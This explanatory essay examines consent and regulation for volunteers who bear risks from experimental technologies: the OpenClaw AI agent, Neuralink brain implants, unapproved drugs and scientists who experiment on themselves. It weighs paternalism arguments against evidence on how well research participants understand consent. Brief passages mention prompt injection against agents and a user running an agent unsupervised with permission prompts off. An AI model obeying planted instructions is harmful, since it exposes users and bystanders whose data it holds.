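# Consent and Oversight for People Who Volunteer to Bear the Risks of Experimental AI Agents and Brain Implants

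## Who volunteers, for what, and which rules apply to them

A volunteer is a competent adult who knowingly accepts a serious risk from an experimental technology that nobody obliges them to use. Some volunteers may need approval from a government agency, an ethics committee and a company, while others need no approval.

A person can install OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model operate a computer, and give it access to their email and files without anyone else's approval.

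A man with a spinal cord injury went through weeks of screening and paperwork to join a trial run by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. During surgery, a robot threads electrodes into his brain.

A woman is dying of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. She asks her doctor for a drug that regulators have not approved.

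Some scientists experiment on themselves. The Croatian virologist Beata Halassy treated her breast cancer by injecting herself with viruses from her own laboratory.

### What AI agents and brain implants do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending email, running commands or spending money, where a chatbot would give its user instructions. OpenClaw has no AI model of its own. It connects a model the user picks, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to the files, programs and messaging apps on the user's computer.

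In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard forwarded some voice memos to his newly installed agent for transcription. The agent downloaded and installed transcription software from the internet, then saved the text to a document on his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls and to ring him when it was ready. It later called him and introduced itself in a slightly robotic voice. Generally, the user states a goal, and the agent breaks it into steps, finds and installs tools, and works around problems. A friend of Béchard's planned to give his own agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit to see what would happen.

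The risk comes from the same access that makes the agent useful. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, describes the add-ons, or "skills", through which OpenClaw opens files, browses the web and runs commands. The agent chooses which skills to use and in what order, so a small mistake in its permissions can grow into a large one. Attackers can also plant instructions in material the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. In the OpenClaw documentation, the developers call the software "both a product and an experiment" and warn that no setup is perfectly secure.

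A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a computer or machine. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how this works. The user imagines an action, such as moving a hand, and sensors detect the electrical activity of brain cells or changes in blood flow and oxygen. Software calibrated to that person's brain then works out what the user intended and sends a command to a cursor, a speech program or a robotic arm. Some BCIs also send signals back into the brain.

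Some of these devices are caps or headbands. Others are placed in, on or near the brain, usually by surgery, though one type is inserted through a vein in the neck. An implant picks up a stronger and more precise signal, so its user can control a device faster and more accurately. Neuralink's implant, the N1, sits in the skull and records through flexible threads that a surgical robot pushes into brain tissue. It gives users another way to operate a computer, but it does not cure ALS or paralysis or restore movement or sensation.

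Researchers first put a BCI inside a person's brain in the late 1990s, and almost all implants since then have been experimental. According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), in March 2026 China became the first country to approve one for commercial use, and none is on sale in the United States. According to the same paper, many implants fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery gives out.

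### How a new drug or device reaches people

Regulators and lawyers call a drug or device investigational while its makers are still testing it and have no approval to sell it. In the United States, two bodies check such a product before anyone in a trial receives it.

According to *Step 3*, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public guide to clinical research, a drug developer has to submit animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, the plan for each study and the results of any earlier use in people. FDA reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable or significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading materials for volunteers, and too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and the agency more often sends comments meant to improve the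 study.

The other is an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. According to *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, an IRB's job is to review each study before it starts and while it runs, and to make sure that participants know the drug is investigational and that any risk to them is necessary, explained and as small as possible.

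Drug trials then proceed in phases. The FDA gives these figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy people or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | | |

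In Phase 1, researchers look for a dose the body can tolerate and for side effects that appear quickly. They usually recruit healthy people, but they test cancer drugs on people who have that cancer. Phase 2 gives a first indication of whether the drug works, but it includes too few people to be conclusive. Phase 3 is large enough to settle the question. It also supplies most of the safety data, because smaller and shorter studies tend to miss rare or slow side effects. In Phase 4, researchers monitor a drug that doctors already prescribe.

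Multiplying the shares in the table shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology puts the chance of approval from Phase 1 at 5.9% for treatments of neurological conditions, and the average wait at 11.1 years.

Device trials follow a different path, since developers cannot test how 80 healthy people tolerate a brain implant. The risks of brain surgery currently restrict implant trials to people with severe disabilities, according to the GAO. A new kind of device usually starts with an early feasibility study. The FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* defines this as a limited investigation of a device early in its development, in a small number of people, which may lead the developers to change the device. These studies generally enroll about 15 people, who may receive a version that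 the company later changes. According to the FDA's advice to developers, the company has to address basic safety but can postpone some laboratory and animal tests until the design settles.

In many cases, a traditional feasibility study comes next, with a final or nearly final design and more data behind it. The pivotal trial is the last step before an application to sell the device. It tests the final design and enrolls as many participants as the statistical analysis requires. The FDA can then take another 12 to 18 months to review the application.

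Neuralink has gone through most of this process. Its first trial, PRIME, was an early feasibility study of both the implant and the robot that inserts it. Before recruiting, the company needed approval from an independent review board and from its first hospital (Medical Design & Development, *Neuralink Recruiting for Human Brain Implant Trials*). The Barrow Neurological Institute, one of the trial hospitals, invited people aged 22 or over who had limited function in all four limbs because of ALS or a spinal cord injury at least a year old (*PRIME Study*). In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had cleared it to start LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by then. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains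 investigational, since permission to run a trial is not approval of the device.

### Consumer, patient, research participant, self-experimenter

The man in the Neuralink trial is a research participant, the status that brings the most protection. The FDA, an ethics committee and the manufacturer must all agree before anyone can enrol him. The researchers must also get his informed consent under federal human-subjects regulations, which set out what they have to tell him. Other countries have their own versions of these checks. UCLH (2025), the London hospital trust that hosts the British arm of the trial, states that the UK medicines and devices regulator approved the implant and the robot for use in the study only.

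The woman with ALS is a patient. In ordinary care, her doctor explains the treatment and its risks, she agrees or refuses, and no committee reviews the decision. Getting an unapproved drug is more complicated, and US law gives her two ways to ask for one outside a trial.

Expanded access is the older of them, and Bodie lists its conditions. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, no comparable treatment and no way to join a trial. Her doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk to her than the disease does. The FDA must find enough evidence to support the use and be satisfied that supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials. The manufacturer must also agree, and it may refuse. Although the purpose is treatment, the FDA regards the doctor as an investigator, so the patient gets much of the protection a research participant has,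 including an ethics committee's review of the plan and the federal rules on research consent.

Right to try is the newer route. Congress created it in May 2018, after 40 states had passed similar laws, and named the act after several people with ALS or Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. A patient qualifies if she has a life-threatening condition, has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed Phase 1 and still be in active development, with no clinical hold. She needs a willing manufacturer and a doctor, but not approval from the FDA or an ethics committee. She must give the doctor written informed consent, but Congress did not define what that consent must contain, and it exempted the route from the federal consent rules for research. It also protected manufacturers from liability, and doctors too unless they act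 recklessly, with gross negligence or with intent to harm.

The OpenClaw user is a consumer who accepts the terms of the software and of the AI model he connects to it. According to *OpenClaw* (2026), an online guide to the program, the software carries the MIT licence. This short licence lets anyone use the code and disclaims all warranty and liability. No official or committee reviews the user's plan beforehand, and nobody checks that he has read the terms. Consumer-protection agencies and courts can step in afterwards if something goes wrong and somebody complains.

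A scientist who injects herself as an experiment may face no rules. US federal research rules have no section on researchers who are their own only subject. Some universities send plans for these experiments to their ethics committee anyway, and others leave the decision to the scientist. If she works alone, with materials she may lawfully make or buy, she needs no one's permission.

These categories are not based on the size of the risk. Suppose the woman with ALS wants a drug that has just finished Phase 1. The molecule and dose could be the same however she gets it, but the approvals differ. Three bodies must agree if she gets it in a trial or through expanded access. Under right to try, only the manufacturer must. If she can make the compound and inject it at home, she decides alone.

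A university that recruited people to test OpenClaw on their own email would normally have to submit the study to its ethics committee, which would ask what could leak and what the participants understood. The same people can install the program at home without any review.

The rules for a BCI depend partly on whether it is implanted. FDA officials told GAO that the agency oversees every implanted BCI, because all of them alter the body's structure and function. An implant for playing video games would therefore fall under FDA oversight too. For a headset, the rules can depend on whether the maker intends it for medical use or for entertainment.

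### The questions that all four cases raise

Consent is valid when a competent person has the relevant information, understands it, and agrees without coercion or deception. A consent form reviewed by an ethics committee is one attempt to meet these conditions, and a tick box above a software licence is a much weaker one, but both can fall short. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that most average users are unlikely to fully understand OpenClaw's security problems. Participants in an early feasibility study face a different difficulty, because the researchers are running the study partly to find out what the risks are.

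A risk ceiling is a level of risk above which research is forbidden, even with valid consent. The FDA comes close to applying one when it halts a trial over unreasonable risk. Under expanded access, a doctor makes a related judgement by weighing the risk of the drug against the risk of the disease. Nobody makes such a judgement for people who experiment on themselves or use OpenClaw.

A self-regarding risk falls only, or almost only, on the person who accepts it. The surgical risk of a brain implant is largely self-regarding, although a family may end up caring for someone the operation has harmed. An AI agent with access to a volunteer's inbox also puts other people at risk, because the inbox contains emails they wrote. These people are bystanders, who bear part of the risk without having been asked.

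## The argument that adults may take risks with their own lives

The woman with ALS can't get her drug without other people's agreement, while the OpenClaw user and the scientist who injects herself can go ahead alone. Many liberal philosophers, meaning those who give priority to individual liberty, think she should be as free as the other two. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

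1. A competent adult has authority over their own body and property.
2. The risk is self-regarding.
3. The adult's choice is informed and voluntary.
4. Therefore nobody else may stop them, either by force or by law.

Friends, doctors and officials may still warn the volunteer and argue with them. The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold. If the risk spreads to bystanders, they have a complaint of their own. If the volunteer misunderstood the risk, they may not have meaningfully chosen it. And if a person's authority over their own body has limits, others might sometimes be justified in stopping even a well-informed volunteer for the volunteer's own good.

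### Mill's harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that only preventing harm to others can justify forcing an adult to do something or refrain from it. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, divides this into the claim that harm to others can justify force, which almost everyone accepts, and the claim that a person's own good never can. The argument for letting volunteers take these risks depends on the second claim.

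Mill imagined an officer who sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to shout a warning. The officer may grab the walker, because the walker doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thought the officer should warn the walker and let them decide. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and those too excited or absorbed to think. Experimental drugs and implants nearly always carry a risk of harm rather than a certainty of it, so Mill's rule leaves the decision to the volunteer, provided someone has warned them.

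Mill treated the sale of poisons in the same way. The state may require a warning label, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. It may also make sellers record who bought what, and for what purpose, to deter murderers. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate, what we would now call a prescription, for every purchase, because that would always make the product expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get.

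Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill for the claim that a person's own good never justifies interference. One, about consequences, holds that restraint is bad in itself, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it. When the conduct is self-regarding, the only justification left is the person's own good. But compulsion usually fails to serve that good, or does more harm than it prevents, because people know their own circumstances better than officials do and care more about the result. Dworkin replies that this argument depends on facts that could turn out otherwise, so it supports only a presumption against interference, which is weaker than Mill's "never".

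Mill himself saw an exception in *Principles of Political Economy*. He thought people judge their own interests poorly when they decide irrevocably, before having any experience of the matter, what will be best for them in the distant future. Someone who agrees to a brain implant is in roughly that position.

In the other argument, Mill holds that choosing one's own way of life is part of being a person, so coercing an adult for their own good denies their standing as an independent agent, however foolish the choice. But he also thought that courts should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery, because that person gives up every later choice. Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that others may restrict a person's freedom to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person.

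### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with someone against their will and for their own good. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not informed or voluntary, while a hard paternalist may also interfere with informed, voluntary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) illustrates the difference with a version of Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, in which the man speaks only Japanese and can't be warned. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know, and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist may still stop him.

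The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft position in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that a person is sovereign over his own life, which "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must be the one to decide what to risk it for. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, sets out how Feinberg measured whether a choice was voluntary. Coercion, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste, and emotions that prevent clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. Few choices are free of all these, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough". The greater and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

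On this sliding scale, a hasty decision may be good enough for someone who wants to try an AI agent on a spare laptop, but not for someone who wants electrodes in their brain. The scale also gives soft paternalists grounds for screening interviews and waiting periods, which slow volunteers down without overruling them.

Feinberg thought that people have the authority to make choices for their future selves. If some young people take up smoking because they like the image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, he thought their choice should stand even if they come to regret it too. By the same reasoning, a volunteer's later unhappiness with an implant would not show that the surgeon should have refused to operate.

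Arneson thinks that Feinberg's appeal to sovereignty would protect even careless or misinformed choices. A sovereign country may base its economic policy on delusions without losing its right to be left alone. If personal sovereignty works the same way, Feinberg has no reason to ask how voluntary a choice was. Feinberg answered that a nonvoluntary choice isn't really the person's own. Arneson calls this an exaggeration, since some people are impulsive by character and like being so. The soft position holds up best against this objection when the volunteer has made a factual mistake, because people who are wrong about what they are taking usually want someone to tell them.

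### Flanigan's right to self-medicate

Jessica Flanigan's *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012) compares two people with diabetes. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but Debbie refuses it and tries diet and exercise because she doesn't want to live by a schedule. Her doctor may not inject, mislead or pressure her. Danny's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Danny would rather take insulin, and he can't legally get it without a prescription. Both have made a risky decision about their own bodies against medical advice, but only Debbie is free to act on hers.

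Flanigan developed this into a book, *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), and summarised it in *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), part of a debate in the libertarian Cato Institute's Cato Unbound. She gives three reasons why doctors need a patient's informed consent. Requiring consent tends to improve health, because patients trust doctors who can't force treatment on them. Patients also know better than doctors what suits their lives as a whole. Most importantly, she thinks people have a right to make intimate decisions about their bodies even when they choose badly. She argues that all three reasons apply to Danny as well as to Debbie.

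She would therefore end prescription requirements and let the FDA test and certify drugs and publish its findings, but not keep drugs off the market. When FDA officials approve a drug, they decide that its benefits justify its risks. Flanigan regards this as a value judgement on which scientists have no special authority, since one patient may gladly accept a side effect that another finds unbearable. She adds that patients can consent to the dangers of an untested drug, whereas nobody consents to dying while a useful drug awaits approval. But buyers consent to a danger only if they know about it, and there may be nobody who could tell them the dangers of an untested drug, which weakens her contrast.

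Flanigan concedes that a right to refuse something doesn't create a right to get it. For example, people may decline to join an exclusive club without having any right to join. Jonathan Quong builds on this point in *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022). According to Taylor's *Special Issue on Jessica Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022), Quong suggests that informed consent protects bodily integrity, which a doctor violates by injecting a patient against her will, but a pharmacist doesn't violate by turning a customer away. Taylor also reports that Flanigan's critics led her to rethink how much protection bodily rights give.

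Quong's reply defeats the charge of inconsistency, because someone can accept informed consent and still support prescription requirements. But it doesn't show that officials are right to refuse Danny insulin. They still need a reason, and the usual one, that insulin would be bad for him, is paternalistic.

### The case for stopping volunteers

Dworkin thinks reasonable people would agree in advance to some paternalism, as a kind of insurance. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. People who know they can be ignorant, weak-willed or frightened might give their government a similar, limited power over them.

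Dworkin has three kinds of situation in mind. The first is a decision that is dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, especially one that could damage a person's ability to make later choices. The second is a decision made under extreme pressure, such as suicide, for which he would accept an enforced waiting period but not an absolute ban. The third is a danger that people know about but don't take in. Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his own seat belt, although he has weighed the risk much as everyone else has. Any of the three situations could apply to a volunteer with a recent diagnosis who is considering experimental brain surgery.

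Dworkin limits this power by requiring the authorities to present strong evidence of the harm they want to prevent and to use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive. He notes that a drug manufacturer has to produce evidence of safety, but he doesn't ask citizens to prove that their self-regarding conduct is safe.

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, goes much further and would ban cigarettes. If someone were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and didn't believe a warning, Conly would grab their arm, and she thinks any sane person would agree. She sees many ordinary choices the same way. In her view, people want long, healthy lives but reason badly about how to get them, and information doesn't correct the mistake. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked, despite public education and high cigarette prices, and she thought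 most of them probably wished they didn't.

Conly also doubts that anyone can separate soft from hard paternalism. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet can recite the risks but have never vividly imagined life with a brain injury. She writes that they "sort of know" the risks, as most people do about most things. Because she sees no sharp line between the two kinds of paternalism, she would judge each restriction by whether its benefits outweigh its burdens, including the psychological burden of being restricted.

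Liberals can accept intervention in the antifreeze example, because the drinker is wrong about what is in the bottle and a soft paternalist would intervene too. Feinberg can also accept that understanding comes in degrees, since he already treated voluntariness that way. But liberals do need some version of the distinction between hard and soft paternalism. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), a chapter in a philosophical handbook, examines Feinberg's account critically and still concludes that the distinction is crucial to most antipaternalist views.

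A better reply starts from Conly's own aim, which, according to a review of *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is to use state power to help people achieve their own ends. That aim fits a smoker who wishes they had never started better than it fits a paralysed man who joins an early trial so that later patients can have a better implant, knowing that his own may do nothing for him. To justify stopping him, Conly would have to show that he has misjudged how to get what he wants. *Against Paternalism*, a libertarian response to her book, adds that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare.

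In *Autonomy's Past and Future* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Flanigan responds to the objection that patients choose badly. She accepts that they make mistakes, but sees no reason to call someone incompetent to choose a drug if they are competent to consent to an operation. In *Why Autonomy Remains the Most Important Value* (Cato Unbound, 2017), she points out that officials may not force people to donate bone marrow, even to save a relative's life. Medicine already limits how far the pursuit of good results can override a person's control of their body.

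In the collection that Taylor introduces, the philosopher Jeffrey Carroll identifies a weak point in Flanigan's confidence in patients. She thinks that voters are too biased to be trusted with drug policy, but that patients are the best judges of their own risks. Carroll sees evidence of bias in many medical decisions too, and concludes that her case has to rest on the patient's authority rather than their good judgement. In *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, Roberts (2020) broadly supports Flanigan but concedes that even the argument from authority would become less plausible if self-medication were catastrophic for many people.

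### Permitting, supplying and encouraging

People often use the liberal argument to defend not only leaving a volunteer alone but also supplying the risky product and encouraging the volunteer to use it. Leaving the volunteer alone follows directly from the premises, but the other two involve a second person, whose conduct affects the volunteer.

Mill called trade a social act and accepted in principle that the state could regulate it, for example to prevent fraud. But he thought a law meant to keep a product out of buyers' hands infringes the buyers' liberty. Flanigan makes the same point with an analogy to abortion, where a law that punished only doctors would still restrict women's right to end a pregnancy. Dworkin calls restricting a seller to protect a willing customer "impure" paternalism, and suggests it may need a stronger justification than usual because the seller loses some freedom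 and gets no protection.

These arguments protect people who are willing to sell to a volunteer, but they don't oblige anyone to sell. Flanigan says that the right to self-medicate doesn't include a right to cheap drugs. Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, supports wider access to experimental treatment but holds that companies, doctors and hospitals must remain free to refuse. They might often refuse. The bioethicist Alison Bateman-House, in Cato Unbound's *Don't Let Medical Autonomy Become Abandonment* (2017), can't foresee a reputable drug maker selling to patients without a system of regulatory approval, and notes that multinational companies stay out of the few countries that have none. If she is right, abolishing the regulator's veto could give patients more legal choice but leave them with fewer trustworthy sellers.

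Quong thinks Flanigan's premises do lead to a claim on suppliers, although she doesn't acknowledge it. Flanigan holds that people may disobey unjust drug laws, and that those laws raise prices. It seems to follow that a patient who urgently needs a drug and can't afford it may take it and pay only what it would have cost under just laws.

Even if nobody may stop a volunteer from taking a risk, the supplier still has duties. The argument works only if the volunteer is informed, and often only the supplier has the information. Flanigan would forbid manufacturers to mislead buyers and would hold them liable for risks they knew about and hid. Roberts points out that Flanigan's objection is to deception, so a manufacturer that openly said it was withholding information about risks would have deceived nobody, and buyers who went ahead would be consenting to unknown risks.

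Roberts also describes a hiker, Clive, who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. A certification board has listed the bridge on its website, and the owner has disclosed the danger in accounts posted online, but Clive has seen neither. Flanigan herself would let a bystander stop him, so she can't think it is enough for the information to be publicly available. Roberts would give pharmacists the same duties to inform customers that doctors have towards patients. Mill wanted warnings about dangerous drugs on the bottle, whereas OpenClaw's security warning is in its documentation, where it helps only the users who read it.

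Mill held that people may advise others to do anything those others are free to do, but he hesitated when the adviser profits from the advice. He set out the arguments for and against letting someone keep a gambling house and declined to say whether the state could justly punish the keeper while leaving the gambler free. He was more definite about alcohol. Dealers gain when their customers drink too much, and he thought this justified restrictions on dealers that would otherwise infringe their liberty. The same reasoning applies to a company that advertises an implant it hopes to sell, or one that charges for AI by the amount used and so earns more when customers leave their agents running.

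Publicity can be a form of encouragement. In *Self-censorship*, Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) distinguish whether a scientist may experiment on herself from whether a journal should publish the results. Even if she is entitled to experiment without interference, publication can help or harm other people, so editors need their own reasons for deciding whether to publish.

### Three hard cases

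Governments sometimes defend motorcycle helmet laws by denying that riders endanger only themselves. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld one such law partly because injured riders could end up dependent on public support. Dworkin calls that reasoning very dubious, and in a country with public hospitals it would also apply to skiing and rich food. So the question is whether the state may overrule an experienced rider who knows the accident statistics and still prefers to ride without a helmet.

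Arneson offers a similar example, a law requiring walkers to wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg defended such laws on the grounds that some walkers wouldn't have thought about the danger, the public would pay for their treatment, and hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson then supposes that every walker knows the risk and carries insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt. The law still seems sensible to him, and it is hard to disagree, since the walker loses so little by wearing a red jacket. But this supports only slight restrictions that prevent grave harm. Dworkin contrasts seat belts, which barely affect a journey, with a ban on mountaineering, which could take away something central to a person's life. Requiring a safer default setting on an AI agent resembles the seat belt rule, while forbidding a paralysed person to enter an implant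 trial is closer to the ban on mountaineering.

The victim's consent is no defence to murder, and Dworkin includes this rule among his examples of paternalism. The rule is better explained by the involvement of a second person, the killer. The victim may have a right to risk or even end their own life, but the killer still needs a justification for taking it, and the victim may no longer be alive to confirm that they consented. Mill's argument about slavery also seems to explain the rule, because death ends all future choice, but refusing life-saving treatment can have the same result, and Flanigan notes that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal. Research on volunteers also involves a second person, so a surgeon may be right to refuse to perform a dangerous procedure on a man even if he is entitled to try it on himself.

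Finally, a man leaves an AI agent running overnight on his own computer with permission prompts switched off, so it no longer asks him to approve each action before taking it. This is easy to justify if the computer is an old laptop with no internet connection and only his own files on it, because the worst outcome is that he loses them. If the agent can reach his email, other people are also at risk.

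Flanigan makes exceptions for risks of this sort. She supports restricting antibiotics and requiring vaccination, because misusing antibiotics or refusing vaccines puts other people at risk. Connor Kianpour, another contributor to the collection that Taylor introduces, argues that her reasoning would also justify regulating varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Some studies link it to psychiatric reactions, and a user who has one could hurt somebody. The owner of the computer is in a similar position. He intends no harm but may not be able to control what he has started. Neither this nor his ownership of the computer settles what anyone should require of him.

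### What the evidence has to decide

No experiment can show whether people have authority over their own lives. Evidence does bear on how strong that authority is, and it decides whether the other premises hold in a particular case:

1. On authority, the factual question is whether competent people who choose for themselves do better or worse than people who need a regulator's permission. Mill's argument from consequences depends on the answer, and so does Flanigan's claim that slow approval costs lives. Records of patients who received unapproved drugs can test part of it.
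2. On self-regarding risk, the questions are who else gets hurt when a volunteer's gamble fails, how often, and who pays. The answers may differ between an injection, an implant and an agent with access to an inbox.
3. On informed choice, it matters whether volunteers understand what they have agreed to, and whether anyone knows the risks well enough to explain them.
4. On voluntary choice, the evidence must show how far illness, desperation and sellers' promises shape a decision, and whether the volunteer can later change their mind. On Feinberg's scale, a choice that nobody can reverse has to meet a higher standard than one that a user can undo by deleting a program.

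## What makes consent valid when the risks are unknown

The argument for leaving volunteers alone depends on their consent being valid. Valid consent requires competence (being able to weigh the information and decide), disclosure of the relevant facts, understanding and voluntariness.

### Four conditions that can fail separately

Suppose a surgeon offers a paralysed man an experimental brain implant. If the man is so depressed that he can't care whether he survives, he may not be competent to consent, even if he can recite every risk.

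Disclosure can fail even when the volunteer is competent, attentive and free to refuse. Millum and Bromwich's *Informed Consent* (2021) gives the example of a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor uses a needle in the lower back to take fluid from around the spinal cord. Up to a third of patients get a headache afterwards. If the consent form mentions only a rare, passing headache, a sensible adult can understand every word, sign willingly and still underestimate the risk.

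People can misunderstand a request even when no one deceives them. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who mishears a doctor's request to take blood as a question about the traffic. The patient says "yes" but hasn't consented to having blood taken.

Consent may not be voluntary when the person asking for it has power over the volunteer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* describes a patient whose own doctor runs the study and who fears worse care if he declines. When the fear is well founded, ethicists have usually treated his consent as invalid, even if he fully understands the study.

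The conditions also come in degrees, and riskier procedures call for stronger consent, as on Feinberg's sliding scale.

### What volunteers must hear and what they must understand

Most codes of research ethics require volunteers to understand everything that researchers must disclose. Surveys suggest that many volunteers don't. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey by Joffe and colleagues of US patients in cancer trials. In it, 29% of patients wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already been proved the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. If valid consent requires understanding all this, many of these patients never gave it, and hospitals should have stopped enrolling people like them, yet few ethicists called for that.

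Millum and Bromwich think the muted reaction may be justified, because disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. They compare two cases in which a researcher tests a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In one, she knows only about A and B, and nobody else knows more. She explains both and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the other, she also knows about C but gives the same explanation and warning. The volunteer understands the same amount in both cases and is equally unable to protect himself against C. But his consent seems valid only when the researcher is honest, so the difference must come from her conduct.

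On this account, disclosure exists to stop one person from controlling another's decision by controlling the information. A researcher must therefore disclose a fact, in language the volunteer can follow, if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it. The volunteer needs to understand only that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. He can consent without understanding the risks, just as someone can lend a car without knowing why the borrower wants it.

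The hard case for this account is Billy, Millum and Bromwich's invented volunteer for a phase 1 trial of a brain stimulator for epilepsy. Billy stares out of the window while the doctor talks, skims the form and asks nothing. But he knows that surgeons will open his skull and implant something, so his consent may be valid. They still think it would be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. That duty is much stricter in a first-in-human study than in a low-risk one, and it sometimes requires researchers to test a volunteer's understanding.

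In a hospital, then, the two views may lead to much the same practice, because a careful researcher would question Billy before operating whichever view she held. The difference matters more for someone who installs an AI agent at home, because that person has nothing like the doctor's duty of care that protected Billy. A developer who honestly publishes every known risk in plain words might meet the disclosure condition even if most users understand very little.

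### When volunteers take research for treatment

In *False hopes and best data* (1987), Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues examined what they called the therapeutic misconception, a research participant's mistaken belief that the study is designed to treat them. A doctor in ordinary practice chooses the treatment and dose that suit the patient. In many trials, researchers assign treatments at random, give some participants a placebo and follow a fixed dosing plan, because the results would otherwise be unreliable.

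The group had interviewed people taking part in psychiatric research. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a lecture by Appelbaum, they reported on 88 participants in 1987:

- 60% did not know that chance would determine their treatment.
- 50% expected their dose to change with their clinical needs.
- 44% did not realise that they might get a placebo.
- 40% expected the researchers to assign treatments according to each person's needs.

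One participant, a 25-year-old woman with a college education, was in a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She described all three groups and explained random assignment correctly. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she had no idea and said, "I hope it isn't by chance". She then decided that her study didn't work that way. She would have passed a test on the consent form, but she hadn't applied what she knew to her own treatment.

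Some researchers replied that this was to be expected of psychiatric patients, but later evidence contradicted them. Lidz, one of the original group, and his colleagues interviewed 225 people in 44 mostly non-psychiatric studies. According to *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument*, 31% had false beliefs about how far the researchers would tailor treatment to them. *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (2004), by Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, analysed interviews with 155 people in 40 trials. Although the interviewers asked directly about risks and disadvantages, 23.9% of participants named none, and only 13.5% named one that came from the design of the study, such as the chance of getting a placebo.

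*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 103 studies that covered 135 groups of participants. On average, 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 67.0% understood the potential risks and side effects. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and only 52.1% understood random assignment. More than a third had a therapeutic misconception. The studies varied widely, so these averages are rough. The paper found no improvement in understanding over the 30 years.

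People in phase 1 trials were more likely than others to know about the risks and their freedom to leave, but less likely to understand the purpose of the study and more likely to have a therapeutic misconception. This is worrying for first-in-human research because someone can take a long list of dangers seriously and still believe that the doctors are running the trial for the patient's sake.

Appelbaum blames small signals, such as trial names like BEST and MIRACL and investigators avoiding the word "experiment", rather than deliberate deception. In 2017 he and his colleagues tested a remedy on 154 people who were considering hypothetical trials. Those who watched a video about how research differs from care scored 26.4 on a scale of misconception from 10 to 50, compared with 30.9 for those who went through a standard consent process. Both groups were about equally willing to take part.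 A dying patient deciding about a real treatment may find the message harder to accept.

### Knowing the odds and expecting to beat them

Some volunteers understand the purpose of a trial and still expect too much from it. Jansen, Appelbaum and colleagues looked for this among 72 patients in early cancer trials in New York (*Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*, 2011; number of patients from Healio's *Unrealistic optimism created ethical dilemma in early-phase cancer trials*, 2011). Most said they knew the trial was meant to produce knowledge and not to treat them.

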